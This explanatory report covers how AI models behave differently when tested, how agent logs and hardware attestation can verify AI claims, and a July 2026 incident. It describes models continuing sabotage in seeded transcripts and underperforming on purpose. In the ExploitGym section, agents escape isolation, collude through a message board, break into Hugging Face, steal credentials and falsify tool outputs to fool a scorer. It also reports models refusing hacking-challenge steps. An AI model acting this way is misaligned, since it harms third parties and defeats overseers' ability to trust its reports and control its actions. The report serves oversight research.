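Studies of the effect have produced different results. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap of more than 1 per cent, and a 2026 study in which models' stated awareness of being tested had little effect on their behaviour. But Fadelli, in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, reports gaps averaging from about 5 to 50 percentage points across ten mostly older or smaller models. Those models faced everyday dilemmas in which a rule required them to set aside a value such as sympathy, and they followed the rule more often when told someone might be monitoring their answers. Differences in the tasks may explain some of this variation.

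A small experiment from November 2026 suggests that newer models may react more strongly to being told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut, then added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of taking the shortcut fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. Because only that line changed, this is good evidence that it caused the difference. But the experiment used a single task, and peralice describes the results as very tentative after a couple of days' work.

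Awareness of being tested can make a model look worse than it is, although the usual worry is that it makes the model look better. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a study by the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen. They tested whether six models respected warnings when acting as agents, and compared the results with the same models' behaviour in similar situations from anonymised logs of OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. References to being tested appeared in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test runs, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 per cent in real use.

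The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to have mattered more than whether they recognised it as a test. When a model worked out that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded in 61.3 per cent of runs. When it thought it was meant to resist malicious instructions planted in its input, and so had reason to distrust a warning, it succeeded in only 22.8 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that they matched tests to real cases only approximately. Confusing scenarios might also have caused both the wrong guesses and the failures. Still, unlike most research on evaluation awareness, the study had a record of what the same models did in real use.

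A tester with access to a model's activations can try to suppress the model's recognition that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. Outside evaluators rarely have that access to commercial models. One evaluator declined to give any verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

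### Situations that have not happened yet

Despite these problems, a test can cover situations that no record of past computation contains. AISI tested what Anthropic's models would do if they were already partway through sabotaging AI safety research. It wrote the earlier steps into the transcript as though the model had taken them, then let the model continue. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage in 13.6 per cent of runs. Opus 5 did so in 2 of 1,482 runs, which puts the 95 per cent upper bound on its rate at about 0.4 per cent if the runs were independent. If neither model had ever been in that position in real use, even perfect logs of everything they had done would not have shown this difference.

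Testers can also change one detail at a time. Oak underperformed when the description of its tools used the usual four-space indentation, but not when it used two spaces. Logs from a company that always used four spaces would show a consistently mediocre model. A tester could reveal the hidden ability by switching to two spaces, but would first need a reason to try that.

Past records can help testers choose and build such cases. Some of Anthropic's audit scenarios continue real sessions in which a model had acted recklessly, which makes them more realistic than invented ones. The tester still has to simulate whatever happens after the real session ends, and OpenAI warns that a model may detect inconsistencies in the simulated tool results and change its behaviour.

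## Logs of what an AI agent did

To check claim D, that Larkfield's agent did only what it reported, a verifier would usually start with the agent's log. Suppose that a customer has booked a hotel room twice by mistake and asks the agent to cancel one of the bookings. The agent's scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools, might log these events:

| Entry | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|
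| Instructions | Larkfield, the scaffold and the customer | The customer's request, and a rule that refunds over £200 need approval |
| Reasoning text | The model | A note that the later booking looks like the duplicate |
| Tool call | The model, through the scaffold | A command to cancel booking 8841 |
| Approval | A person or a second model | The customer's confirmation |
| Result | The hotel's booking system | Notice of a cancellation and a £240 refund |
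| Closing message | The model | A statement that the duplicate is gone |

The entries come from different sources, so they differ in value as evidence. The reasoning text and the closing message are self-reports, while the hotel can confirm the result from its own database. The instructions are easy to overlook, but a reader who didn't know about the £200 rule could not tell that skipping the approval was a violation. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, note that an agent's instructions may come partly from the test, partly from the scaffold and partly from the model's provider, which can make it hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent saw.

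The log's value as evidence also depends on where it is stored and who can write there. If the scaffold keeps the log on the machine where the agent runs commands, the agent may be able to edit it. If the scaffold sends entries to a separate Larkfield server, the agent should be unable to change them afterwards, but Larkfield's administrators still can.

### Signed, append-only records

An append-only store accepts new entries but does not let anyone change or delete old ones. To let outsiders check this, a recording program can sign each entry on arrival, add it to a hash chain, and regularly send the latest hash to someone outside the company.

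But a signature protects whatever the recorder received, whether or not it was true. If a faulty booking system reports a cancellation that never happened, the recorder will sign the false report, and the signature will be valid. The same is true if the agent or Larkfield tampers with the information before it reaches the recorder. The chain also doesn't reveal actions that bypassed the recorder, such as the agent contacting the hotel through a channel nobody had thought to log. Attestation can show that the recorder was running the expected software, but that software can still receive false input.

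To catch such errors, a verifier could check whether the booking still existed in the hotel's database and whether the refund had reached the customer's bank account.

### What logs reveal that scores hide

Most benchmarks for agents record only whether the agent completed each task. An agent that fails because of a typo gets the same zero as one that fails by deleting a branch of a project's code. Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators must read the logs to learn whether a score reflects real ability, whether that ability would carry over to ordinary use, and whether the agent did anything dangerous.

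They demonstrate this on the airline version of τ-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers by looking up and changing bookings in a database while following a policy document. The score is the share of tasks that an agent would complete on all five attempts. This is demanding, since an agent that succeeds at a task four times in five would complete all five attempts only about a third of the time.

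Kirgis and colleagues looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, or that the more capable agents failed more often than the weaker ones. They gave the logs and the official answers to two language models, which judged whether the agent's answer should have counted as correct. The researchers then checked each task by hand and found faults in 25 of the 50. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the policy that the agent had to follow. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average score of the 13 agents from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent.

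Most of that rise came from dividing by fewer tasks. An average of 20.8 per cent over 50 tasks amounts to 10.4 tasks, and 40.0 per cent over 25 tasks amounts to 10, so the agents had earned almost nothing on the tasks that the researchers removed. This is unsurprising, because the search began with tasks that nearly every agent had failed. Such a search is less likely to find faults that let an agent pass when it should have failed. Still, half the benchmark was unsound, and Kirgis and colleagues later learned that another group had separately found many of the same problems.

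The logs also revealed a difference between agents with similar scores. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer had instructions to press for an exception to the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about the same, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. An airline choosing between them would want to know this, because customers would soon discover which agent was easier to persuade.

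*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), a larger project, found similar problems across several kinds of work. It ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000, and used a language model to search 1,634 transcripts from three of them. In eight cases on a web-research benchmark, the agent had found the official answer online, in the published dataset or in a paper. In about 40 per cent of failed tasks, the agent had met at least one obstacle it had not caused, such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file. Such logs can therefore show that a score is too low as well as too high.

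Kapoor and colleagues also found actions that would have done serious harm outside a test, such as booking a flight with the wrong credit card. A benchmark that checks only for a correct answer may give this failure the same score as a polite refusal. Some of the project's own results were invalid because the official software for τ-Bench included an agent that learned from worked examples, some of which came from the test itself. The researchers noticed this only when they analysed the logs, after they had paid for the runs.

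### Reading logs reliably

Analysts have to find such events in logs that can run to millions of words. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure based on current practice at AISI, METR and elsewhere. The analyst decides what the analysis is for, gathers the logs into a database, reads some of them, and turns the general question into specific signals to look for. The analyst then builds a scanner, which is an automated search for those signals, and compares its results with human judgements before drawing statistical conclusions.

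In their worked example, the researchers examined a set of hacking challenges on which models had done unexpectedly badly. They read some of the transcripts and found that models had refused to carry out important steps, often calling them too dangerous, which partly explained the low scores. A search for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" caught a few cases but missed refusals that used other wording. The researchers then asked a language model to sort whole transcripts into four grades of refusal. In early trials, it sometimes carried on with the hacking challenge instead of grading the transcript.

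Scanners built on language models also struggle with long transcripts, sometimes report things that are not there, and may favour text written by similar models. Dubois and colleagues recommend making the scanner cite the lines that support each finding and having people check a sample of its results. The sample should include transcripts where the scanner found nothing, so that people can estimate how much it missed.

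Reading logs takes a lot of work, and Kirgis and colleagues accept in theory that the effort would be better spent on building sound benchmarks. But they argue that designers cannot foresee every shortcut an agent will find, especially as tasks become longer and success becomes harder to define. The airline case partly supports the argument for better benchmarks, since contradictory policies and wrong database entries are ordinary design faults, but the researchers found those faults by reading logs. And no improvement to the scoring of answers would distinguish an agent that considered deceiving its evaluators and then answered honestly from one that never considered it.

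A harder objection is that the AI systems that read the logs may be wrong, so someone would have to evaluate them too. Kirgis and colleagues answer that looking for one specified behaviour in a transcript is much easier than doing the task. This is plausible for an airline refund, where a person can check the finding in a few minutes. But an investigation of a real incident in 2026 had to rely on AI readers for far harder material.

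### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent had to break into a program through a specified security flaw and bring back a secret string, called a flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. The benchmark's designers had unintentionally made many of the tasks impossible, 30 to 40 per cent by their own estimate. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

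Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. On 8 July, one of them found that it could leave messages for other agents in an internal store of software packages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, obtained credentials for its internal systems, and downloaded four private code repositories.

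The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the benchmark's paper and believed that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating.

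OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, but the agents' belief that it did led many of them to look for ways to falsify their transcripts. At least 20 per cent of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied expressed a clear interest in tampering. In the cases the investigators saw, the stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer rather than a person. This complicates the case for log analysis, because an agent has more to gain from falsifying its log when its score depends more heavily on it.

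### What the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They obtained a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' unedited reasoning text. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models, which they estimated was worth about $400,000.

At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. They noted in a draft that this set was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected more broadly by whether the agent had used the message board. They revised their report substantially because of the additional transcripts. Searching for signs of the break-in would have under-represented agents that used the board for other purposes.

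To compare the two sets of records, the investigators took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. Most of the transcripts had small gaps and some ended early, so they thought they had a little over 90 per cent of what the agents did there. This is a good practical test of completeness, but it can't detect activity that left no trace on the board.

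Other gaps were harder to measure. The agents had also exchanged messages through outside services, though apparently far fewer. The transcripts did not include times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Agents had been leaving one another messages since May, but the investigators saw no board messages and only one transcript from before 6 July. For the rest, OpenAI assured them that they were missing no critical steps.

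### Falsified entries

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained tool calls that the agent had falsified. In one, the agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious experiments like this one, and no agent that had falsified tool calls on a large scale to hide what it was doing.

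The true number is probably somewhat higher, because the automated search missed several cases that the investigators found in other ways, including one by the agent that had started the message board. More skilful falsification would also have been harder to find. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that much of it occurred, because they would have expected to see some attempts that fell between the crude tests and a perfect deception. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the same automated searches that missed some of the crude tests.

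The falsified entries were already false when the system stored them, so if a recorder had signed each one on arrival, every signature would have been valid. A log is partly a self-report if the agent can influence its contents, even if the agent cannot access the stored log.

Agents also aimed to remove older entries that showed them cheating. Some edited files on their own machines, but these were only local copies. The investigators found no case of an agent changing the real transcript afterwards or successfully deleting anything from the message board, but they could not rule out either. Agents had gained control of the systems that held the board by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it.

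OpenAI states in its report that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered outputs Wijk and colleagues found in transcripts supplied by OpenAI. The company may have been referring to different logs or runs. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it was published, and checking its claims was outside their agreed task.

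The agents had trouble with their own records too. After some agents impersonated others on the board, an agent introduced signatures. Nineteen agents published public keys on the morning of 13 July, and by the end of the day they had signed about 430 messages. A signature let the others confirm that an order to stop or proceed came from the agent named in it.

### Who read the transcripts, and who could edit the findings

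Many of the transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so the investigators gave most of the reading to other agents. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, but the investigators could check only part of it.

Some of the errors they caught were serious. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third reported that an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent-looking description, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but were not confident they would have noticed.

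The counts of messages and participants are more reliable than the accounts of what the agents were thinking, because a person can check a count by sampling. Judging that an agent was sincerely trying to help its peers depends on long stretches of reasoning text, and in this case another copy of a participating model had often selected and summarised that text.

OpenAI also had some control over what the investigators could publish. They were free to describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. Their private report contained more than 100 passages of raw reasoning text. OpenAI allowed them to quote 30 publicly, so they paraphrased others. They say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that some of their editorial decisions reflected a wish not to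 discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future.

These terms were unusually generous, and the resulting report includes much that is embarrassing for OpenAI. But the transcripts were not fully independent records, because OpenAI generated them, stored them and chose which to hand over. The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and could not run the research model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved. They noticed no signs that OpenAI had edited the transcripts, but relied on its word that it had not.

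### Hugging Face's records

Hugging Face had its own evidence and publicly disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Four days later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside storage account that the agents had used. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. It also reported that its investigation had found the same storage account and the network address of OpenAI's package store.

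This is stronger evidence than either company could have produced alone, because the two gathered their records separately and for different reasons, and Hugging Face had no obvious motive to protect OpenAI. The records also match on when the attack ended. Hugging Face reported that it shut the attackers out on 13 July, and the transcripts from that day show agents discovering that their stolen credentials no longer worked.

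Even so, the agents had gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems, so they may have been able to reach some of its logs. A victim's logs also reveal little about motive. They can show which files an intruder opened, but only the agents' reasoning text showed that they wanted to understand a test's scorer.

Outside records like these are particularly useful for finding actions missing from an agent's transcript. But a verifier investigating Larkfield's agent might not know whom to ask for them, because an agent with internet access could have contacted anyone.

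### The alert in June

OpenAI had evidence of the problem two weeks before its agents got into Hugging Face. On 27 June, a security tool detected a port sweep, a systematic probing of network connections, inside the company's research systems. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and found that the agents were using the package store to post messages to each other and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call response staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

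The activity continued until it disabled the package store late on 4 July. After another alert the next day, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the store. They took it offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet appreciate that the message board existed or why it mattered, even though staff had identified it in June. On 8 July, agents reached the internet again and set up a new board.

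The monitoring worked in June, and people read the results and largely understood them. The evidence did not lead to effective oversight because nobody with the authority to stop the test acted on it, and it had not reached the people who approved the restart.

OpenAI has since extended its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning text. OpenAI estimates that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but an earlier alert would not necessarily have led to a different decision. A new rule for responding to the most severe alerts may matter more. Staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under that rule, OpenAI would probably have paused the test on the day of the 27 June alert.

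## Attestation: signed measurements of hardware and software

The value of a signed log entry depends on what software used the key, and attestation is a way to find out. Suppose that in June a customer wants to check claim A, that Larkfield serves the model the laboratory tested in March. Larkfield's engineers control the server's operating system and everything that runs on it, and could make any of it report anything, so the check has to begin with something that runs before their software does.

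### One attestation from start to finish

When a server powers on, it first runs code from read-only memory built into the hardware. This code loads the bootloader, which loads the kernel (the core of the operating system), and the kernel starts the applications. In a measured boot, each stage computes a hash of the next stage, called a measurement, before running it.

The measurements go into a register on a security chip, often a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Software can only "extend" the register, not write a value of its choice to it. Extending replaces the old value with a hash of that value and the new measurement, as Haab (2025) explains in *Trusted Platform Module (TPM)*, so the register works as a hash chain.

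Suppose the register starts at zero, and the bootloader, kernel and application have measurements m₁, m₂ and m₃. The register then takes these values in turn:

r₁ = H(0 ‖ m₁)

r₂ = H(r₁ ‖ m₂)

r₃ = H(r₂ ‖ m₃)

If Larkfield installs a modified kernel, the bootloader measures it before running it, so r₂ and r₃ both change. Once running, the modified kernel can add further measurements, but it cannot remove its own because the hash is one-way, as Arthur and Challener explain in *Platform Configuration Registers*. To restore the expected r₃, the kernel would have to find an input that hashes to that value, which is impractical.

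The checker, who is the customer or someone acting for it, now sends the server a nonce. The security chip signs the register value and the nonce together, using a key held in the hardware, and returns the result, called a quote. The checker confirms that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the nonce is the one it sent. It then compares the register value with a reference value calculated in advance from the approved software. A mismatch doesn't reveal which stage changed, so servers usually supply a list of the separate measurements as well. The checker can hash these in sequence to see whether they produce the signed value.

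The nonce shows that the signature is recent, but the measurements may be much older. If Larkfield's server started in March and has run ever since, a quote signed in June describes what the server loaded in March. Someone could have altered the running kernel in April without changing the register. The server's state could also change a moment after it signs.

### Who vouches for what

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the standard names for the parties involved in attestation. It comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards.

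| Role | Task | For claim A |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the signed measurements | Larkfield's server |
| Verifier | Judges the measurements and issues a result | An independent checking service |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The customer |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's hardware and keys | The chip manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | The laboratory for the weights, the manufacturer for the firmware |

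The verifier's job here is narrower than in the treaty literature, because someone else decides what to do about the result. Nothing measures the read-only code that runs first, so the verifier has to rely on the manufacturer, as endorser, to vouch for it. Engineers call such a component a root of trust.

One organisation can hold several of these roles. NVIDIA makes the most widely used AI chips, vouches for their keys, and distributes the chips' reference values through a public service described on an IETF wiki page. NVIDIA also runs a verifier. In servers that combine Intel processors with NVIDIA chips, according to Intel's documentation, Intel's service verifies the processor and NVIDIA's service verifies the NVIDIA chip.

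NVIDIA describes attestation as "independent confirmation" that systems are authentic, unmodified and operating as intended. A customer checking claim A mainly needs confirmation that is independent of Larkfield, and attestation provides it, but the confirmation still depends on NVIDIA. Customers can compare the measurements with the expected values themselves, but NVIDIA supplies both the software for doing so and the expected values.

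A failed check must also have consequences. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) warns that attestation does nothing for security if the verifier only logs the results and nobody reads them. A common remedy is to encrypt something the server needs, such as the model's weights, and release the decryption key only after the server passes the check.

### Isolated environments on processors and AI chips

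A TPM can help show what a server loaded, but it doesn't prevent the operator's software from reading or changing a program later. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) add that protection. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes how TEEs developed. Early versions such as Intel's SGX protected a single application, had little memory and needed specially written software. Newer ones, such as AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, so ordinary programs can run inside.

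The hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines on a server, can normally read everything in their memory. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts data before it leaves the chip, with keys that no software can read. The hypervisor still allocates memory and can see which parts are in use, but it cannot read the contents. The hardware measures the virtual machine's initial contents at launch and signs the measurement on request.

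Large models run mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), which have memory outside the processor's control. NVIDIA's H100 therefore has an isolated mode, with its own keys and measured start-up. A program in the confidential virtual machine can check the GPU's attestation, open an encrypted connection to the GPU, and pass both attestations to the customer.

By default, the GPU's attestation covers only the fixed hardware configuration, the firmware, and the state of the hardware at start-up, according to NVIDIA's list of measured components. The driver, the program through which the operating system controls the GPU, is not on the list. According to a reply in the developer-forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the GPU signs measurements of the firmware that the driver loads onto it, but NVIDIA's attestation does not check the driver directly.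 To check the driver, a verifier would have to rely on the measurement of the virtual machine.

### Measuring the model

Those components don't include the model, so Larkfield could run a quantized copy that costs less to run on a genuine H100 with current firmware, and the GPU's attestation would still be valid. The virtual machine's launch measurement usually doesn't cover the model either, because servers normally load weights from storage after launch. Sokolov points out that attesting to a particular model requires someone to build a measurement of that model into the system, and not all deployments include one.

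Tinfoil, which sells private inference, has a design that could be adapted for this purpose. Its launch measurement covers a configuration file and a small program that runs first. The program enforces the requirements in the file, fetches attestations from the GPUs, and adds the results to the signed report. If Larkfield's file contained the hash of the March weights, the program could hash the weights before use and stop if the two hashes didn't match. The customer could rely on this check because the hardware had already measured the program that performed it.

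The timing of the check matters. If the program hashes the full-precision weights and a later step quantizes them, the hash will match the laboratory's even though the model answering the customer is not the one the laboratory tested. Gloria Z warns that checking too early in the loading process, or failing to specify the order of the values, could allow two quite different models to share a hash without anyone breaking the hash function.

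Measurements can also omit settings. The security company Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's attested AI service, and Gloria Z reports that the audit heavily emphasised incomplete measurement as a source of vulnerabilities. For claim B, suppose that Larkfield can turn off its safety filter by changing one setting when the program starts. If the measurement omits that setting, the server produces the same valid attestation with the filter on or off. This may be the weakness in attestation most likely to matter in practice, because an oversight is enough to cause it.

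Credentials for running programs have a related limit. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) examine a widely used kind, which a service issues only after checking the properties of the program requesting it. They write that it "authenticates the container and not the content". It can show that a trusted program is at the other end of the connection, but not what the program will do next. They add that a model card, a developer's description of its model, offers no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model is the one described.

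### Availability and cost

Gloria Z writes that by June 2026, Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil had AI services based on confidential virtual machines in production. Google Cloud, Microsoft's Azure and Tencent rented out confidential virtual machines. Alibaba Cloud offers them with attested GPUs.

The AI services use attestation mainly to convince users that the company cannot read their messages. A user's app checks the server's attestation and opens an encrypted channel to the isolated environment before sending anything. With the developer's permission, an auditor could make the same check without seeing any messages. This is a promising basis for claims A and B because the companies already have a commercial reason to build it. But a service can keep messages private whichever model it runs, so an auditor would still need the measurement to include the model and the filter.

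The isolated environment may also contain less than a customer assumes. Gloria Z gives the example of someone who runs an agent in one of Amazon's environments and confirms that the software is exactly what they installed. The agent gets its answers from Claude over the internet, so the attestation covers the agent's software but not the model, and the user's data is not private from Anthropic.

Isolation slows inference, partly because the system must encrypt data passing between the CPU and the GPU and stage it through a buffer. The H100 trial by Cai and colleagues suggests that a busy service may slow only slightly, but it is weak evidence of how much a large model spread over many chips would slow.

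Providers also lose some flexibility. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* requires every GPU on a server to be in confidential mode and does not support dividing a GPU between virtual machines. False alarms can be expensive too. The Trusted Computing Group notes that the largest AI systems need almost every component to work, and that one bad attestation signal could lead operators to wrongly condemn hardware worth millions. Operators who see frequent false alarms will also be tempted to ignore real ones.

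Attesting to a whole data centre is harder than attesting to one server. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes attestation for the company's network switches and cards as well. But Aarne, in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, calls the existing technologies a "patchwork" and argues that without precise standards, regulators cannot require them and states cannot agree on them. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, attestation of work on AI chips also still needs research and development before it is good enough for governance.

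### Tying an agent's actions to a machine

A quote describes the state of a machine, but claim D concerns particular actions. Sokolov's 2026 experiment linked the two by using the quote's field for extra data, which the chip signs along with the register values. Sokolov hashed the recorded outcome of an action together with a fresh nonce and put the hash in that field, so a single signature covered both the outcome and the machine's state. One register held a placeholder for the model's fingerprint.

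Sokolov then tried four cases:

| Case | What the verifier received | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | A fresh quote from a machine in the expected state | Attested |
| Swapped model | A valid signature, but a different value in the model's register | Contested |
| Replay | The quote from the normal case, sent in reply to a new nonce | Expired |
| Forged outcome | A false outcome presented with the quote from the normal case | Rejected |

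The swapped model is the most important case for Larkfield. The action record was in order and showed proper authorisation, so a reader with only the log would have accepted it. But the quote showed that the machine had not loaded the declared model. Sokolov distinguishes this result from a missing or outdated quote because it is positive evidence of a discrepancy.

The experiment is a very early test of the idea. It ran on an emulated chip and involved no real agent. Sokolov wrote the action record in advance, with its authorisation already in place. The model's fingerprint was an invented value rather than a hash of an actual model. A simplified stand-in for the verifier checked the signature, nonce and registers but not the manufacturer's endorsements. Sokolov offers the scripts and data on request but had not yet published them. All four verdicts are what one would expect from the properties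 of hashes and signatures, so the experiment mainly shows that the parts can be made to work together.

Even on real hardware, the signature would show only that the measured software had submitted this outcome while the machine was in this state. Like any signature on a log, it would not show that the outcome was true. It also would not show that the model produced the outcome from the recorded input. A third party who repeated the request could get a different answer, because model output is often partly random. A similar binding could connect a test result to the model that produced it, with the same limits.

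### Whether the software is safe

A valid attestation shows that a program is unmodified, whatever the program does. If a photo-storage app sends every user's pictures to an advertiser, attestation can confirm that the server is running exactly that app. The Trusted Computing Group therefore considers a software hash meaningful only when it is linked to something like an audit.

For claim B, an auditor would first read the source code of Larkfield's filter and the code that sends requests through it. The auditor must then confirm that this source code produced the program with the attested hash. The best way is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical program. But reproducible builds are not yet the norm, and AI companies' software is often complex and secret. A common substitute is to have an outside service, which the auditor must trust,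 compile the program and sign a statement of what went into it.

Customers cannot each audit every update, so the Trusted Computing Group suggests that they share the results of a single audit. It also recommends publishing each program in an open repository, with a log that nobody can later alter. The log makes it harder for Larkfield to install a malicious version for a day and then deny that it existed, although it does not guarantee that anyone has inspected the program.

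A reviewed program may still contain bugs. Someone who exploits a kernel bug after launch may be able to change files or disable checks while the launch measurement remains correct. Designers try to reduce this risk by leaving out everything the service doesn't need, including the tools administrators normally use to log in and make changes.

### Whether the keys are sound

Every quote also depends on how the manufacturer handles keys. According to Gloria Z, anyone who obtained a chip's secret key, or was able to certify a new one, could in principle sign a valid-looking quote for any software without having the chip. The forged quote would pass all the verifier's calculations.

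Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to give a chip its key. The manufacturer can generate the key elsewhere and copy it onto the chip, but then every step of the transfer has to stay secret. Alternatively, the chip can generate the key internally and never release the secret half. This is safer, but an attacker who interfered with the process might get the manufacturer to certify the attacker's key instead. Either way, the customer cannot see what happened in the factory.

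This is probably an acceptable risk for a customer checking claim A, because Larkfield would have to steal a key from a chip manufacturer, or persuade the manufacturer to help it cheat, to save money on inference. The Trusted Computing Group points out that collusion is less likely when the vendor and operator are separate. This safeguard is weaker if the cloud provider designs its own chips, as more of them now do, because the customer then has to trust one company in both roles.

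The arrangement would be much harder to trust under a treaty, because only a few companies hold the root keys for these chips and a state might be able to pressure those within its borders. Gloria Z thinks that relying only on vendors based in the same country is probably unacceptable under a treaty. The same problem affects other checks that use a chip's identity, including proposed checks of its location.

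### Whether other machines were idle

An attestation covers only the environment that produced it, and an operator can run others. NVIDIA's release notes describe support for several confidential virtual machines on one server, each with its own GPU, so Larkfield could show an auditor a perfect attestation from one virtual machine while a second trained an undeclared model. The first could not detect the second because the two are isolated from each other.

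Gloria Z estimates how much computing a small gap could hide. Take a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, and suppose that 1 per cent of the capacity is unaccounted for:

100 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁷ operations a second

10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

A treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, sets a strict threshold of 10²⁴ operations. The calculation is rough, and chips run well below their maximum speed in real training, so the hidden run would take longer. Even so, a verifier with valid attestations for 99 per cent of the data centre could miss a prohibited training run.

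Attestation alone cannot establish claim C, that no undeclared training took place. Requiring every chip to attest would narrow the gap, but the verifier would need a complete list of chips, and a chip could switch to a different workload after attesting.

### Machines in the prover's own building

Researchers with physical access to the machines have defeated commercial trusted execution environments. Gloria Z explains that the original designs were mainly concerned with software attacks, such as an administrator trying to read a customer's data. Locked cages and cameras were meant to deter physical tampering. When the party making a claim about its computation also owns the building that houses the hardware, attestation does not justify the "absolute trust" in GPU infrastructure that NVIDIA promotes its services as a way to establish. Birkholz and colleagues observe that a device may deserve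 more trust on one's own premises than in someone else's possession.

How much this matters depends on the prover. Larkfield could save some money by serving a cheaper model, but it would need skilled staff to tamper with its servers, and any of them might reveal it. A state that wanted to train a forbidden model could have years of access to the hardware, and it could put pressure on vendors and use its intelligence service. Attestation may therefore be good evidence in a commercial dispute but inadequate for a treaty.

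Gloria Z, who wrote the assessment during a MIRI fellowship but does not speak for the institute, is fairly optimistic. Gloria Z thinks the security flaws are numerous but fixable, and expects companies that sell private AI services to pay for much of the work. The harder problems are trusting the vendors' keys and accounting for all the computing in a data centre. Gloria Z also acknowledges that a company gains little by defending its service against a hostile state, so companies may stop paying before the technology is strong enough for a treaty.

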